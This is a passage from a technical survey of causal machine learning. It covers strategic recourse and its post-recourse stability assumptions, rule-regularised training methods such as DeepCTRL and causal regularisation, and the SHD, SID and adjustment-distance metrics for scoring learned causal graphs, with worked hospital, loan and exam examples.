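Avasarala and colleagues prove that refitting converges if κ is below a limit, which is lower when actions take little effort or their effects spread strongly through the graph. For their two datasets the limit was about 0.00000001, but refitting also converged at much larger values. On semi-synthetic loan data it failed to converge at κ = 5, 10 and 15, while on records of credit card clients in Taiwan it converged within a few rounds at every value they tried. After people had followed the advice, the stable models predicted better than a model fitted without planning for their response. This advantage grew with κ, and the stable models stayed close to the best models found by an extensive random search.

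The researchers also describe these models as reducing the incentive to game, but the evidence for that is weaker. The experiments measure prediction error and which features people change, not how many people improve. The outcome score for the Taiwanese clients is the output of a logistic regression on their features, and the researchers also used regression to estimate how actions affect that score. A feature that only predicts default may therefore be treated as a cause of it. The method also requires a known causal graph.

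### Why a second application is not a counterfactual

The three-step calculation keeps the applicant's personal term fixed. In May 2026, Plečko and colleagues objected that real recourse involves a second, later decision, when some of the hidden conditions have changed, so a counterfactual about the first application is the wrong quantity to compute.

They illustrate this with a student who fails an exam and can retake it two weeks later. The score is

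office hours + 2 × ability − stress + sleep

and the pass mark is 1. Office hours count as 1 if the student attended and 0 otherwise, and the other three terms are hidden, each with mean 0 and variance 1. The student didn't attend and scored 0. With the hidden terms fixed, attending would add exactly one point, so the student would certainly pass. In reality, ability stays the same but stress and sleep will be different. Given the first score, the score after attending has mean 1 and variance 10/3, so the student has a 50% chance of passing. A student who ignores the advice still has a 29% chance, where the fixed-person calculation gives zero.

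The 2020 paper on imperfect causal knowledge had already noted that hidden conditions may change between loan applications, and recommended its group method for those cases. That method redraws the hidden terms behind every affected feature, which treats the student's ability as if it changed as easily as their sleep. Plečko and colleagues allow for intermediate cases by splitting each hidden term into a lasting part and a changing part.

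To predict the second outcome from ordinary records, they assume what they call post-recourse stability:

- The hidden terms behind features that the action doesn't affect stay the same.
- For features that the action does affect, the lasting part of the hidden term stays the same, and the changing part comes from the same distribution as before.

Stability fails if people typically do better on a second attempt because of practice, or if retakes are more stressful. If average stress rises by 1 and average sleep falls by 1, the student's chance of passing drops from 50% to 14%. The other assumption is hard to reconcile with the objection itself, since an applicant's rent can go up between applications whatever the applicant does.

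Under stability, records show how the affected features will be distributed among people who have acted, but not how well a person's percentile before acting predicts their percentile afterward. Plečko and colleagues model this link with a copula, a function that joins two distributions by relating percentiles in one to percentiles in the other. They use Frank's copula and express its single parameter as a rank correlation τ, which is 1 if everyone keeps the same percentile and 0 if the old percentile doesn't help predict the new one.

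In the simulated version of the loan example, the personal term has a standard deviation of $2,500. The applicant's term of $2,500 is therefore at the 84th percentile among people with the same salary. A raise to $85,000 is enough only if the applicant's personal term is at least that high again. The chance of this is 100% with τ = 1, about 44% with τ = 2/3, and 16% with τ = 0. A salary of $100,000, which was higher than necessary according to the causal calculation, would succeed 98% of the time even with τ = 0.

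With more features, the method works through the graph from causes to effects. It finds the person's percentile for each affected feature, draws many new percentiles from the copula, and converts them into feature values that fit the new values of the causal parents. Running the model on each resulting profile gives the probability of acceptance.

Ordinary records can't be used to estimate τ because each person appears in them only once. Plečko and colleagues therefore suggest repeating the calculation with several values of τ, as they do for a dataset of 10,459 applicants for home equity credit. Estimating τ requires "recourse data", which record the same people before and after they act. These data can also be used to test whether the copula fits. In simulations with 5,000 ordinary records and 500 before-and-after pairs, the test rarely rejected a correct copula and usually detected a wrong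 one. A rejection may mean that the percentiles follow another copula, that stability fails, or that the graph omits a confounder, and the test can't distinguish between these causes.

If the test rejects the copula, a lender with enough pairs can predict each new value directly from the old value, its old causes and its new causes. In a simulation where everyone moved to a higher percentile, this was more accurate than either the copula or a prediction that ignored the person's past. All these pairs were simulated, so the experiments give no evidence about how stable real applicants are. Real pairs would come only from people who acted after the model rejected them. Reweighting can correct for this if the decision to act depends only on recorded features, but not if it depends on something unrecorded, such as motivation.

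### Scoring recourse

Budde, Majumdar and colleagues (2026), in *From Universal to Individualized Actionability*, list validity and low cost as the main aims of recourse, along with feasible actions and plausible results. Improvement-focused methods add the improvement rate. The scores differ in how much a researcher has to know about the true causal model:

| Score | What it measures | Does it need the true causal model? |
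|---|---|---|
| Validity | Share of people whom the model accepts after they act | Yes, to find their features after the action |
| Cost | Effort of the action, by a chosen formula | No |
| Plausibility | Whether the resulting profile resembles real ones | Yes, to find the profile, but not to judge it |
| Improvement rate | Share of people whose real outcome becomes favourable | Yes, including the equation for the outcome |

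Anyone with access to a model can check that it accepts the profile proposed by a counterfactual explanation. This check makes explanations look better than they are, because it doesn't show that the suggested action leads to that profile. Causal methods can similarly look perfect if researchers score them with the same equations that produced the advice. In the loan simulation, the search required advice that the linear equations predicted would succeed, but under the true equations that advice succeeded for only 19% of people.

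Researchers therefore usually score validity and improvement in simulations. They could instead follow people who act, which doesn't require a known causal model but shows only the result of the action each person took. Both scores include people who would have succeeded anyway. In the exam example, the advice has a validity of 50%, but it raises the chance of passing by only 21 percentage points.

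The cost of a change, meaning the effort it takes, is easy to compute but hard to model realistically. A common formula divides each change by the feature's range and adds up the results, which assumes that the same change is equally hard for everyone. Beretta (2026), in *Towards Realistic Models of Change*, argues that effort is subjective and that standard causal recourse also ignores how long actions take to have an effect. For example, advice to get a degree may be useless to someone who needs work now, even if it would be the best advice for someone who can wait four years.

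Budde and colleagues let people say which features they can't change and how hard the others are to change. Ruling out features substantially reduced the validity and plausibility of the recommendations, because some people had no good option left. Preferences among the remaining features had milder effects. Accounting for these limits also revealed that the difficulty and plausibility of the recommended changes differed between social groups, which a single standard of what people can change had hidden.

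## Training models to obey causal rules

Causal recourse brings in causal knowledge after a bank has trained its model. Someone who already knows something about cause and effect, such as that a drug helps on average, can also use that knowledge during training. Rule-regularised learning adds a penalty to the ordinary loss when the model breaks a stated rule:

total loss = prediction loss + λ × penalty

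The number λ sets the weight of the rule relative to the data. Some methods under this label penalise the model's predictions, others penalise its slopes or the weights of individual features, and others steer a search through candidate rules or graphs.

The hospital example shows what a penalty can do. Suppose the hospital lost its notes on severity and trains a model to predict recovery from treatment alone. The model predicts 58% with the drug and 70% without it. Now add the rule that treatment must not lower the prediction, and let the penalty be the amount by which it does. With (half) the squared error as the prediction loss, raising λ moves the two predictions toward each other, and from λ = 0.06 upward both are 64%. The hospital can also demand a minimum benefit. With a large enough λ, the results are:

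| Rule | Prediction with the drug | Prediction without it | Implied effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58% | 70% | −12 points |
| Effect not negative | 64% | 64% | 0 |
| Effect of at least 5 points | 66.5% | 61.5% | 5 points |
| Effect of at least 15 points | 71.5% | 56.5% | 15 points |
| (True result of intervening) | 70% | 55% | 15 points |

The rule corrects the sign of the effect but gives no information about its size. It restricts which functions the model can learn, but the records remain confounded. Training then selects the permitted function that fits those records most closely, which only just satisfies the rule. Even if the hospital requires the correct 15-point effect, both predictions are 1.5 points too high.

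If the hospital still has its notes on severity, a model that uses them already predicts a gain of 10 points for mild patients and 20 for severe ones, so the rule changes nothing. With only a few dozen patients, the rule could still help by excluding effect estimates that are negative only by chance.

### Teachers and adjustable rules

An influential early method used rules about language, not causes. Hu, Ma and colleagues (2016), in *Harnessing Deep Neural Networks with Logic Rules*, trained a network to classify sentences as positive or negative. Their rule was that a sentence of the form "A but B" should have the same sentiment as B. At each training step they build a "teacher" by adjusting the probabilities p of the network, the "student", to fit the rules better:

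q(y | x) ∝ p(y | x) × exp(−C Σₗ λₗ (1 − rₗ(x, y)))

Here rₗ is a number from 0 to 1 for how well label y satisfies rule l, λₗ is the confidence in that rule, and C is the overall strength. Suppose the student gives a whole sentence a 60% chance of being positive but gives the part after "but" only 10%. In their scoring, "positive" then satisfies the rule to degree 0.55 and "negative" to degree 0.95. With their settings of C = 6 and λ = 1, the teacher's probability of "positive" is 12%. The student then trains on a mixed loss:

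(1 − π) × loss(true label, student) + π × loss(teacher's prediction, student)

The weight π starts at 0 and rises during training, because the early teachers are poor. Hu and colleagues reported that accuracy on a standard set of film reviews rose from 87.2% to 88.8% for the student and 89.3% for the final teacher.

The gain from learning the rule did not hold up when Krishna, Jyothi and Iyyer (2018) repeated the experiment from 100 random starting points in *Revisiting the Importance of Encoding Logic Rules in Sentiment Classification*. Training with the teacher raised average accuracy only from 87.7% to 88.0%. Training normally and applying the formula once to the finished network raised it to 88.7%, and doing both gave 88.8%. Most of the benefit therefore came from imposing the rule on each new sentence, and very little from what the student had learned.

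With a fixed penalty, a researcher has to choose λ before training and start again to change it. DeepCTRL, which Seo, Arık and colleagues (2021) presented in *Controlling Neural Networks with Rule Representations*, makes the strength adjustable afterward. The network has one encoder for the data and one for the rule, and a number α between 0 and 1 sets the share of each. The same number weights the two losses:

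α × rule penalty + ρ × (1 − α) × prediction loss

where ρ puts the two losses on the same scale at the start. Training draws α at random, mostly close to 0 or 1, so that the network learns to work at every strength. The user then picks α when making predictions.

Seo and colleagues tested DeepCTRL on a simulated double pendulum with friction, using the rule that its energy must fall over time. At every α, DeepCTRL predicted the next position more accurately than a network trained without the rule, and broke the rule less often. Its lowest error was similar to or lower than that of a network trained with a fixed penalty, and it could follow the rule more often. This test favours the method because the rule is a law of physics and the data agree with it apart from slight measurement noise. In the hospital without severity notes, the rule and the records conflict, so a model that follows the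 rule more closely predicts those records less accurately.

DeepCTRL can also train a network to follow rules such as "sales rise when the price falls". It changes the input price slightly and penalises the network if predicted sales move the wrong way. Although the rule sounds causal, the method changes only the price given to the network, not the price in a shop.

### Matching a network's effects to prior knowledge

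Kancheti, Reddy and colleagues (2022), in *Matching Learned Causal Effects of Neural Networks with Domain Priors*, turn such input changes into a general method. An expert states a property of a feature's effect, such as "no effect" or "rising effect", and the penalty compares the network's slopes with the slopes that the property requires:

R = (1/N) Σⱼ max(0, ‖∇ⱼf ⊙ M − δGⱼ‖₁ − ε)

For each of the N training examples, ∇ⱼf lists how fast the output f changes with each input. M keeps only the features the expert has described, δGⱼ holds the required slopes, and ε is a tolerance. The total loss is the prediction loss plus a weight times R. If a feature should have no effect, its required slope is zero. If it should have a rising effect, Kancheti and colleagues choose a simple curve, such as a straight line, and tune it for the best accuracy on held-out data.

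In one test, a network predicted whether homes in a Boston suburb were worth more than average, and the expert's prior was that more rooms raise the value. The penalty cut the gap between the learned effect of rooms and the prior from 0.994 to 0.036 (root mean squared error), while accuracy fell from 88.2% to 85.3%. This confirms that the penalty works as an optimisation method, but it provides little evidence about house prices, because the gap was measured against the same prior that the training enforced.

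The "causal effect" here is the effect of an input on the network's output. Kancheti and colleagues point out that no hidden confounder can distort it, because the inputs are the only causes of the output and all of them are recorded. But the effect of the number of rooms on the real price can still be confounded, so they have to assume that the expert's prior is correct. Tuning the curve on held-out data doesn't fix this, since those data have the same confounding. In the hospital example, without severity notes, tuning would favour the flattest line that still counts as rising.

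The expert also has to say whether the rule describes a direct or a total effect. For example, owning a dog has no direct effect on a person's body mass index but may lower it by making the person walk more. A rule about the direct effect restricts only the slope for dog ownership, while a rule about the total effect must also include the effect through walking, which requires a causal graph and equations for how the features affect each other.

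Kancheti and colleagues also report that the penalty makes models more robust. When they added heavy noise to the inputs of a model that classified cars by fuel economy, accuracy was 79.7% with the penalty and 68.4% without it. With light noise, the model without the penalty was slightly more accurate. Correct causal knowledge may explain the gain, but controlling a network's slopes can also make it less sensitive to noise even when the causal rule is false.

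### Causal regularisation

Ordinary regularisation shrinks a model's weights to stop it from fitting chance patterns in the sample. Two papers, both called *Causal Regularization*, adapt it to causal questions in different ways.

Bahadori, Chalupka and colleagues (2017), in *Causal Regularization*, shrink features more if they are unlikely to be causes:

minimise prediction loss + λ Σᵢ cᵢ |wᵢ|

where wᵢ is the weight of feature i and cᵢ is the estimated probability that it does not cause the outcome. The estimate comes from a neural network, the detector, that they trained on simulated pairs of variables with known causal relations. It relies on the assumption that nature sets the distribution of a cause independently of the mechanism that turns it into an effect.

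Another version penalises squared weights. With uncorrelated features on a common scale, it divides each weight by 1 + λcᵢ. Suppose a true cause has an ordinary regression weight of 1, a non-cause has a weight of 2, and λ is 3. A perfect detector gives weights of 1 and 0.5, so the true cause ranks first. A detector that guesses at random gives 0.4 and 0.8, which keeps the original order. A detector that assigns 90% probability to the wrong answer for both features gives 0.27 and 1.54, so the non-cause outweighs the true cause by even more than it did without the penalty.

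Bahadori and colleagues applied the method to 17,081 medical codes in the records of patients with and without heart failure. It predicted heart failure as well as ordinary regularisation did, with an AUC of 0.83 (the chance that the model ranks a random patient who develops the disease above one who does not). When they instead discarded every feature that the detector rejected before fitting a model, the AUC fell to 0.73. A clinical expert who did not know which method had produced which codes judged more of the new method's top 100 to be causes. This result is encouraging, but it is one person's opinion and doesn't test the size of any effect.

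*Causal Regularization* (Janzing, 2019) proposes shrinking all the weights, without using a detector. It models the outcome as Y = Xa + E, where X holds the features, a holds their true causal effects, and E is everything else. In a small sample, E correlates with X by chance, which adds an error to the regression's estimate of a. A hidden common cause makes E correlate with X however large the sample is, and the resulting error has the same algebraic form. If the two errors also have the same distribution, the shrinkage that counters overfitting will also counter confounding.

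For this claim, Janzing has to assume that many independent hidden sources feed into both X and E in random proportions, with the proportions for E drawn independently of those for X. The confounding then points in a random direction, as sampling noise does. Janzing stresses how strong this assumption is and asks readers not to quote the claim without it.

The usual way to set the amount of shrinkage, cross-validation, tests a model on held-out data. It doesn't work here because the held-out data contain the same confounding. Janzing instead estimates the strength of the confounding from the regression weights, which under the assumption tend to concentrate on combinations of features that vary little. In simulations with 30 features and 1,000 examples, this clearly improved on both unshrunk regression and a guess of no effect in 69% of runs, against 8% for cross-validation. (Both figures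 are for ridge regression, which penalises squared weights.)

The hospital doesn't fit the assumption, since it has one treatment and one dominant confounder. Shrinkage would move the raw estimate from −12 points toward 0, but never past 0 to the true +15. It can also make an estimate worse. If the doctors treated 40% of mild cases and 60% of severe ones, the raw comparison would show a gain of 6 points, and shrinkage would move that estimate further from +15.

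### Rule learners built for invariance

Other methods learn the rules themselves. People easily read if-then rules as causal claims, often wrongly. In *ESC-Rules* (Glauer, West and colleagues, 2022), a network learned rules that predict the results of programmes to help people stop smoking, with penalties for long or contradictory rules. One rule raises the predicted result if the trial has a competing interest with a pharmaceutical company. This may well improve the prediction, but giving a trial such an interest would not help smokers quit.

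*Invariant Causal Set Covering Machines* (Godon, Bauvin et al., 2023) combines rule learning with invariant causal prediction. Its algorithm builds a list of conditions that must all hold, such as "over 60 and a smoker", by adding one condition at a time. It rejects a condition if, among the people who fail it, the outcome still depends on the environment. It stops when the outcome no longer depends on the environment among the people who meet every condition so far. This avoids testing every subset of features, but it assumes that the true mechanism is such a list plus noise, that faithfulness holds, and that the environment doesn't affect the outcome directly.

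In simulations with two true causes and seven irrelevant features, the algorithm used only the true causes in 96% of runs. A version of invariant causal prediction for non-linear relations did so in 97% of runs with five irrelevant features, but in none with seven. The new algorithm was also tested on six of the real tasks from Nastl and Hardt's study. It found more of the listed causes than the ordinary rule learner on four tasks, but made more errors on five. In the income task, its error was 32%, compared with 27% for the rule learner. Since the test data came from the same mix of environments as the training data, these errors don't show how either method would perform in a new environment.

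Du, Ramamoorthy and colleagues (2021), in *Beyond Discriminant Patterns*, did test rule learners under changed conditions. They combine many rules into one classifier and score each candidate by

(p + 1)/(p + n + 2) − λβ

where p and n are the numbers of positive and negative examples that the rule covers, and β is larger if the rule uses features that the causal graph marks as unstable. When no suitable graph is available, a second version penalises differences in loss between examples that should be equivalent, such as images of the same digit in different colours. Both versions worked well on artificial data. On six real datasets, however, the method had the best test accuracy only once, by 0.3 percentage points, against two rivals that use no causal graph.

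### Causal graphs as training constraints

Some recent work builds causal knowledge into the search for a graph or the wiring of a network as a hard constraint, which rules out every model that violates it. *Estimation-Prediction Tradeoff in Causal Probabilistic Temporal Graphs* (2026) proposes, as future work, deleting connections in a neural network until a path runs from an input to an output exactly when the graph has an arrow between them. *Moment Matters* (2026) imposes known orderings on causal discovery, such as one gene being upstream of another.

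A soft constraint penalises some graphs or makes them less probable, without ruling them out. *Graph Autoencoder for Process Monitoring* (2026) penalises a learned graph of an industrial plant for departing from one that engineers have drawn from the plant's layout and control loops. The penalty skips links the engineers are unsure about. The method needs this guidance because plant data may not vary enough to reveal the causal structure. *Incorporating Expert Knowledge into Bayesian Causal Discovery* (2025) allows both hard and soft constraints, and *A Knowledge-Informed Pretrained Model for Causal Discovery* (2026) prefers soft signals because human knowledge is often coarse and uncertain.

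Soft constraints are safer if the data can correct them, but observational data often can't. With the two coin models, for example, an expert who starts out 90% sure that X causes Y should still be 90% sure after a million observations. Even a tiny penalty will then determine which way the arrow points.

### Wrong rules and the meaning of compliance

In the version of the hospital example where staff record severity a week after treatment, the data are the same, but the drug actually lowers recovery by 12 points. A model trained with the rule that treatment must not lower recovery will again predict 64% for everyone, so its predictions will not show the harm.

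The training results would not reveal the mistake. In both versions of the hospital, the model obeys the rule completely, and the rule raises the mean squared error by 0.0036. A loss of accuracy therefore does not prove that a causal rule is wrong, since a correct rule reduces accuracy by the same amount when the data are confounded.

A model's compliance with a rule it was trained to follow also isn't evidence that it discovered the rule, because training would have produced compliance either way. A fairer test is to leave the rule out of training and check whether the model follows it anyway. Krishna and colleagues ran this test on a classifier that used word representations from ELMo, an early language model. Without the rule, the classifier got 86.5% of "A but B" sentences right, compared with 78.7% for the original network and 83.4% for that network with the rule imposed on its predictions.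 The ELMo classifier's predictions were also already closer to the rule, so imposing it brought no significant gain.

For a causal rule, even this test would show only that the pattern is in the data. A model trained without any rule on the hospital's treatment and recovery records would indicate that the drug does harm, which is true in one version of the hospital and false in the other.

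## Scoring a learned causal graph

Causal recourse, adjustment formulas and some training constraints all need a causal graph. When experts can't supply one, researchers try to infer it from data. They usually test a discovery method on a system whose true graph they know, and measure how far the learned graph is from the true one. Some measures count wrong arrows and others count wrong conclusions about interventions, and the two kinds can rank the same methods in opposite orders.

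### Counting wrong arrows

Edge precision is the share of learned arrows that are in the true graph, and recall is the share of true arrows that the method found. F1 combines them as 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), which is high only if both are high. All three range from 0 to 1. Accuracy, the share of variable pairs classified correctly, would be misleading because most pairs in a typical graph have no arrow between them. With 40 variables and 30 arrows, an empty graph matches the true graph on 750 of the 780 pairs, or 96%, but its recall is 0.

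The structural Hamming distance (SHD) is the number of edges to add, delete or reverse to turn the learned graph into the true one. For p variables it ranges from 0 to p(p − 1)/2, the number of pairs of variables, and lower is better. Li and Kilbertus (2025), in *Graph Distance Based on Cause-Effect Estimands with Latents*, point out that researchers apply it differently. For example, a reversed edge adds 2 to the distance instead of 1 if it counts as a deletion plus an addition.

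Suppose the true graph is X→Y→Z. Candidate A adds the arrow X→Z, and candidate B reverses X→Y, which gives X←Y→Z.

| | Precision | Recall | F1 | SHD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Candidate A | 0.67 | 1 | 0.8 | 1 |
| Candidate B | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |

A has the higher F1 score. But some researchers ignore the direction of the arrows, which raises B's F1 to 1 and leaves A's at 0.8.

### Counting wrong effects

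Peters and Bühlmann (2013), in *Structural Intervention Distance (SID) for Evaluating Causal Graphs*, proposed the structural intervention distance (SID), which is the number of ordered pairs of variables for which the learned graph gives the wrong interventional distribution. For p variables, it ranges from 0 to p(p − 1). To derive the effect of one variable on another, Peters and Bühlmann adjust for the first variable's parents in the learned graph. If the second variable is one of those parents, the graph implies no effect.

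To put numbers on the example, suppose X is a fair coin toss and each arrow in the true graph copies a value with a 10% chance of error. The table shows how often the second variable would be 1 if someone set the first to 1.

| Effect | Calculation under B | Truth | According to B | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X on Y | Y is a parent of X, so no effect | 90% | 50% | Wrong |
| X on Z | Adjust for Y | 82% | 50% | Wrong |
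| Y on X | No adjustment | 50% | 90% | Wrong |
| Y on Z | No adjustment | 90% | 90% | Right |
| Z on X | Adjust for Y | 50% | 50% | Right |
| Z on Y | Y is a parent of Z, so no effect | 50% | 50% | Right |

Candidate B therefore has an SID of 3 out of 6, and candidate A has an SID of 0. X and Y have the same parents in A as in the true graph, so A gives the correct result for all four of their effects. Z has both X and Y as parents in A, which correctly implies that Z affects neither. The extra arrow only allows for a direct effect of X on Z, which is zero in the data.

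The SID counts an effect as wrong if the learned graph gives the wrong answer for at least one distribution that the true graph could produce, so it doesn't depend on the 10% error rate. This could make the count too high for a particular dataset. But when Peters and Bühlmann generated 20,000 random pairs of graphs with random linear effects, the SID equalled the number of wrong effects every time.

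Candidate B is Markov equivalent to the true graph, so observational data alone could not have ruled it out. Under faithfulness, they could have ruled out candidate A, because X and Z are independent given Y. Yet the SID is 0 for A and 3 for B. These scores make sense as a measure of how useful each graph is for predicting interventions, but B's score is harsh on an algorithm that may have done as well as the data allowed.

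One wrong arrow in a graph of p variables changes the parents of at most two of them, so it can make at most 2(p − 1) effects wrong. In a five-variable example, Peters and Bühlmann show that one reversed arrow can reach this limit, making 8 of the 20 effects wrong, while one extra arrow makes none wrong.

We can therefore learn little about effects from an SHD alone. *CauTion* (Peng, Wu et al., 2026) combines several discovery algorithms with a language model and reports its main results as SHD and F1. On a benchmark with 76 variables, its SHD is 28, against 69 for the next-best method that uses a language model, which is a large improvement in the arrows. But if all 28 mistakes were extra arrows, every effect would be right, and otherwise the limit allows up to 4,200 of the 5,700 effects to be wrong.

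### Empty and complete graphs

The SHD of an empty graph is the number of true arrows, so it is low when the true graph is sparse. In one simulation, Peters and Bühlmann generated graphs with 40 variables and about 30 arrows, and gave each method 100 samples. Greedy equivalence search (GES), which looks for the equivalence class that best balances fit and simplicity, had an average SHD of 45.4, while an empty graph would have averaged about 30.

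A complete graph, with an arrow between every two variables, can instead score well on SID and badly on SHD. If its arrows follow the true causal order, its SID is 0, because it contains every true arrow and the extra ones don't add errors. With 40 variables it has 780 arrows, so its SHD from a true graph with 30 arrows is 750. It is also useless as an explanation, because it doesn't rule out any effect of an earlier variable on a later one.

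Peters and Bühlmann regard extra arrows as a statistical problem that a good regression method can handle with enough data. But with 100 samples and up to 38 variables to adjust for, the estimates would be very noisy. Peters and Bühlmann suggest also reporting the difference in the number of arrows between the two graphs. If this difference and the SID are both zero, the graphs are identical.

The SID also can't distinguish between learned graphs when the true graph is empty, because they all have an SID of 0. The variables are independent, so any adjustment correctly gives an effect of zero.

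### Matching the distance to the user's method

The SID assumes that people will adjust for the parents of the treatment, but there are other ways to derive an effect from a graph. Henckel, Würtzen and Weichwald (2024), in *Adjustment Identification Distance*, turn this choice into part of the metric. They pick a rule for deriving effects, apply it to every ordered pair in the learned graph, and count the formulas that are wrong in the true graph. Each rule gives its own adjustment identification distance, which also ranges from 0 to p(p − 1):

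- **Parent adjustment** gives the SID.
- **Ancestor adjustment** concludes that there is no effect if the learned graph has no directed path from treatment to outcome. Otherwise it adjusts for all direct and indirect causes of the treatment.
- **Optimal adjustment** also starts by checking for a directed path. If there is one, it adjusts for the variables that give the most precise estimate. These are the other direct causes of the outcome and of any variables between treatment and outcome, leaving out the treatment's own effects.

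Adjusting for parents is common but usually imprecise, because the parents explain the treatment and may explain little of the outcome.

All three distances are 0 for candidate A and 3 for candidate B. A third candidate, C, shows how they differ. It omits Y→Z, leaving X→Y and an unconnected Z. All three distances are 2 for C, but they count different errors. With parent adjustment, the user estimates the effect of Y on Z from the data, adjusting for X, and gets it right even though C has no arrow there. But Z has no parents in C, so the user mistakes its correlations with X and Y for effects of Z. With the other two rules, the user sees no path from X or Y to Z and wrongly concludes that neither affects Z, but gets the effects of Z right.

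The number of wrong effects also depends on the adjustment method in larger graphs. Henckel and colleagues generated 300 random graphs with 30 variables and deleted one arrow from each, so the SHD was always 1. Of the 870 effects in each graph, an average of 2.0 were wrong with ancestor adjustment, 5.9 with optimal adjustment and 11.2 with parent adjustment.

The ancestor distance is 0 exactly when every ordering of the variables that fits the learned graph also fits the true one. The SID can still be large when the ancestor distance is 0. For example, if the true graph is a complete graph on ten variables and the learned graph is a chain in the same order, the ancestor distance is 0 but the SID is 64 out of a possible 90.

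Henckel and colleagues also made the calculation much faster. Within a minute, the original SID program could compare sparse graphs of up to 256 variables, while their program for the same distance could handle up to 13,601.

### Algorithms that return an equivalence class

Many algorithms return a Markov equivalence class, which they draw as a graph with some undirected edges. For the true graph X→Y→Z, the right answer is X–Y–Z, which stands for the chain, the fork X←Y→Z and the reversed chain X←Y←Z. Their SIDs are 0, 3 and 6. The score for finding exactly the right class therefore depends on the convention:

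| How the researcher scores X–Y–Z | Wrong effects out of 6 |
|---|---|
| Lower and upper bounds on the SID | 0 and 6 |
| Assume that every undirected edge has the right direction | 0 |
| Pick one of the three graphs at random | 3 on average |
| Adjustment distance from the true class | 0 |
| Adjustment distance from the single true graph | 6 |

Peters and Bühlmann use the bounds, which reflect the uncertainty about edge directions but can be too wide to be informative. *The Robustness of Differentiable Causal Discovery in Misspecified Scenarios* (Yi, He and colleagues, 2025) follows earlier work in assuming that undirected edges have the right direction. This favors algorithms that return a class. If one algorithm returns X–Y–Z and another returns the fork, neither has found the direction of X→Y, but the first gets a perfect score and the second has an SID of 3.

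Kugler and colleagues used SHD to compare an algorithm called FLOP with DirectLiNGAM, which infers directions from non-normal noise, on graphs with 50 variables. To score FLOP, they picked a random member of the equivalence class. FLOP scored better on random graphs, where the classes were small and the random pick determined few directions. DirectLiNGAM scored better on chains, where the class has 50 members, even though FLOP had found the right links.

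Henckel and colleagues assume instead that a user who sees an undirected edge won't guess its direction. If the learned class doesn't determine an effect, they treat it as claiming that the effect is undetermined, and check that claim against the true class. This is the most sensible convention for a user who would rather have no answer than a wrong one. But any two classes that leave every effect undetermined are at distance 0, so Y–X–Z gets a perfect score even though it puts the wrong variable in the middle.

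Before scoring, the researcher must also convert the true graph to its equivalence class. The single true graph determines every effect, so scoring the right class against that graph would count all six of its claims that an effect is undetermined as wrong. An empty graph would score 3, which is better than the right class would score.

### Hidden variables and time series

None of these distances allows for hidden confounders. *Sequential Causal Discovery with Noisy Language Model Priors* (2025) evaluates algorithms whose output can represent such confounders, so it converts the output to an ordinary equivalence class and reports bounds on the SID. This conversion loses what the algorithm found about confounding, because an ordinary class can't represent a hidden common cause.

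Li and Kilbertus define a distance for graphs in which a double-headed arrow stands for a hidden common cause. With hidden variables, an effect may have several correct formulas or none, and not all of them are adjustment formulas. For each ordered pair, the method lists the formulas that each graph yields, simplifies them, and compares the two lists. The score for the pair is

1 − (formulas in both lists) / (formulas from the learned graph)

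The score is 0 if both graphs imply that the data can't determine the effect, and 1 if only the true graph does. It is also 1 if the learned graph wrongly implies that there is no effect. The average over all pairs, the fixing identification distance, ranges from 0 to 1.

For example, suppose that a drug affects recovery and that an unrecorded trait affects both who gets the drug and who recovers. If the learned graph has the arrow from drug to recovery but omits the trait, it gives a formula for an effect that the data can't determine, which scores 1. The learned graph correctly shows that recovery doesn't affect the drug, which scores 0, so the distance is 0.5. If the two graphs are swapped, the learned graph gives no formula for an effect that the true graph determines, and the published rule would divide by zero.

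Li and Kilbertus tested the distance on 420 random graphs with five variables. On average, reversing an arrow changed it most and adding or removing a hidden common cause changed it least, though the effect of a hidden common cause was sometimes large. The distance had a correlation of 0.82 with SHD, so in graphs this small the simpler count captures much of the difference. It had a correlation of only 0.29 with a distance based on whether the graphs imply the same independences. The main obstacle is the amount of computation required, which grows faster than exponentially with the number of variables.

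For time series, the score also depends on how the researcher draws the graph. *One Thing Leads to Another* (Butler, Machlanski and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes a window graph, which shows the delay of each effect, from a summary graph, which shows only which series affects which. If an algorithm finds that X affects Y after two days when the true delay is one day, the window graph has one missing arrow and one extra, for an SHD of 2, while the summary graph is correct and has an SHD of 0. Summary graphs can also contain cycles, which rules out the SID and the adjustment distances.

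### When the metrics disagree about the best method

In the simulation with 40 variables, the PC algorithm had the best SHD but did badly on SID. Yi and colleagues found a similar reversal on graphs with ten variables. Their samples depended on earlier ones, which violates an assumption of both methods in the table.

| Simulation | Method | SHD | SID |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peters and Bühlmann, 40 variables | PC | 22.6 | 91.3 to 124.2 |
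| | GES | 45.4 | 58.9 to 65.9 |
| | Greedy search assuming equal noise | 43.7 | 37.2 |
| Yi and colleagues, 10 variables | PC | 14.5 | 44.8 |
| | Sorting by variance | 18.8 | 16.5 |

PC's best case on SID is worse than GES's worst case. Peters and Bühlmann explain that PC identifies links between variables more reliably than their directions. With five variables and 100 samples, a random graph beat PC on SHD in only 8 of 100 runs, but it beat PC's upper bound on SID in 77. The greedy search did best on SID partly because the simulation satisfied its assumption of equal noise, which allowed it to infer directions.

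Sorting by variance puts the variables in order of increasing variance and then regresses each one on those before it. Its high SHD and low SID are what one would expect from a graph with roughly the right order and too many arrows. When the noise level differed between two parts of the data, Yi and colleagues found an even larger reversal. PC was ahead on SHD, 13.8 to 17.9, and far behind on SID, 47.5 to 8.6. PC lost on SID even though the scoring convention gave it the right direction for every undirected edge. (Sorting by variance exploits a regularity of simulated data, so these results don't show that it would work as well elsewhere.)

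### Which metric to use

SHD is a natural choice when the goal is explanation, such as finding out which proteins act directly on which others, because each arrow is itself a finding. Precision and recall are also useful if a false arrow would do more harm than a missing one, for example by leading a laboratory to investigate a link that doesn't exist. Results should include the SHD of an empty graph as a baseline.

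For estimating effects, an adjustment distance is better, computed using the adjustment rule the user will apply. It can also be restricted to the effects that matter. A hospital that wants to know how a drug affects recovery doesn't need a graph that is right about every other pair of variables. Li and Kilbertus suggest using such distances to compare graphs from different experts when nobody knows the true graph. If both graphs lead to the same formula for the effect of interest, the experts' disagreement doesn't affect the estimate. But these distances count wrong formulas, not the size of the resulting errors, so a formula with negligible bias adds as much to the distance as one that gets the sign of a large effect wrong.

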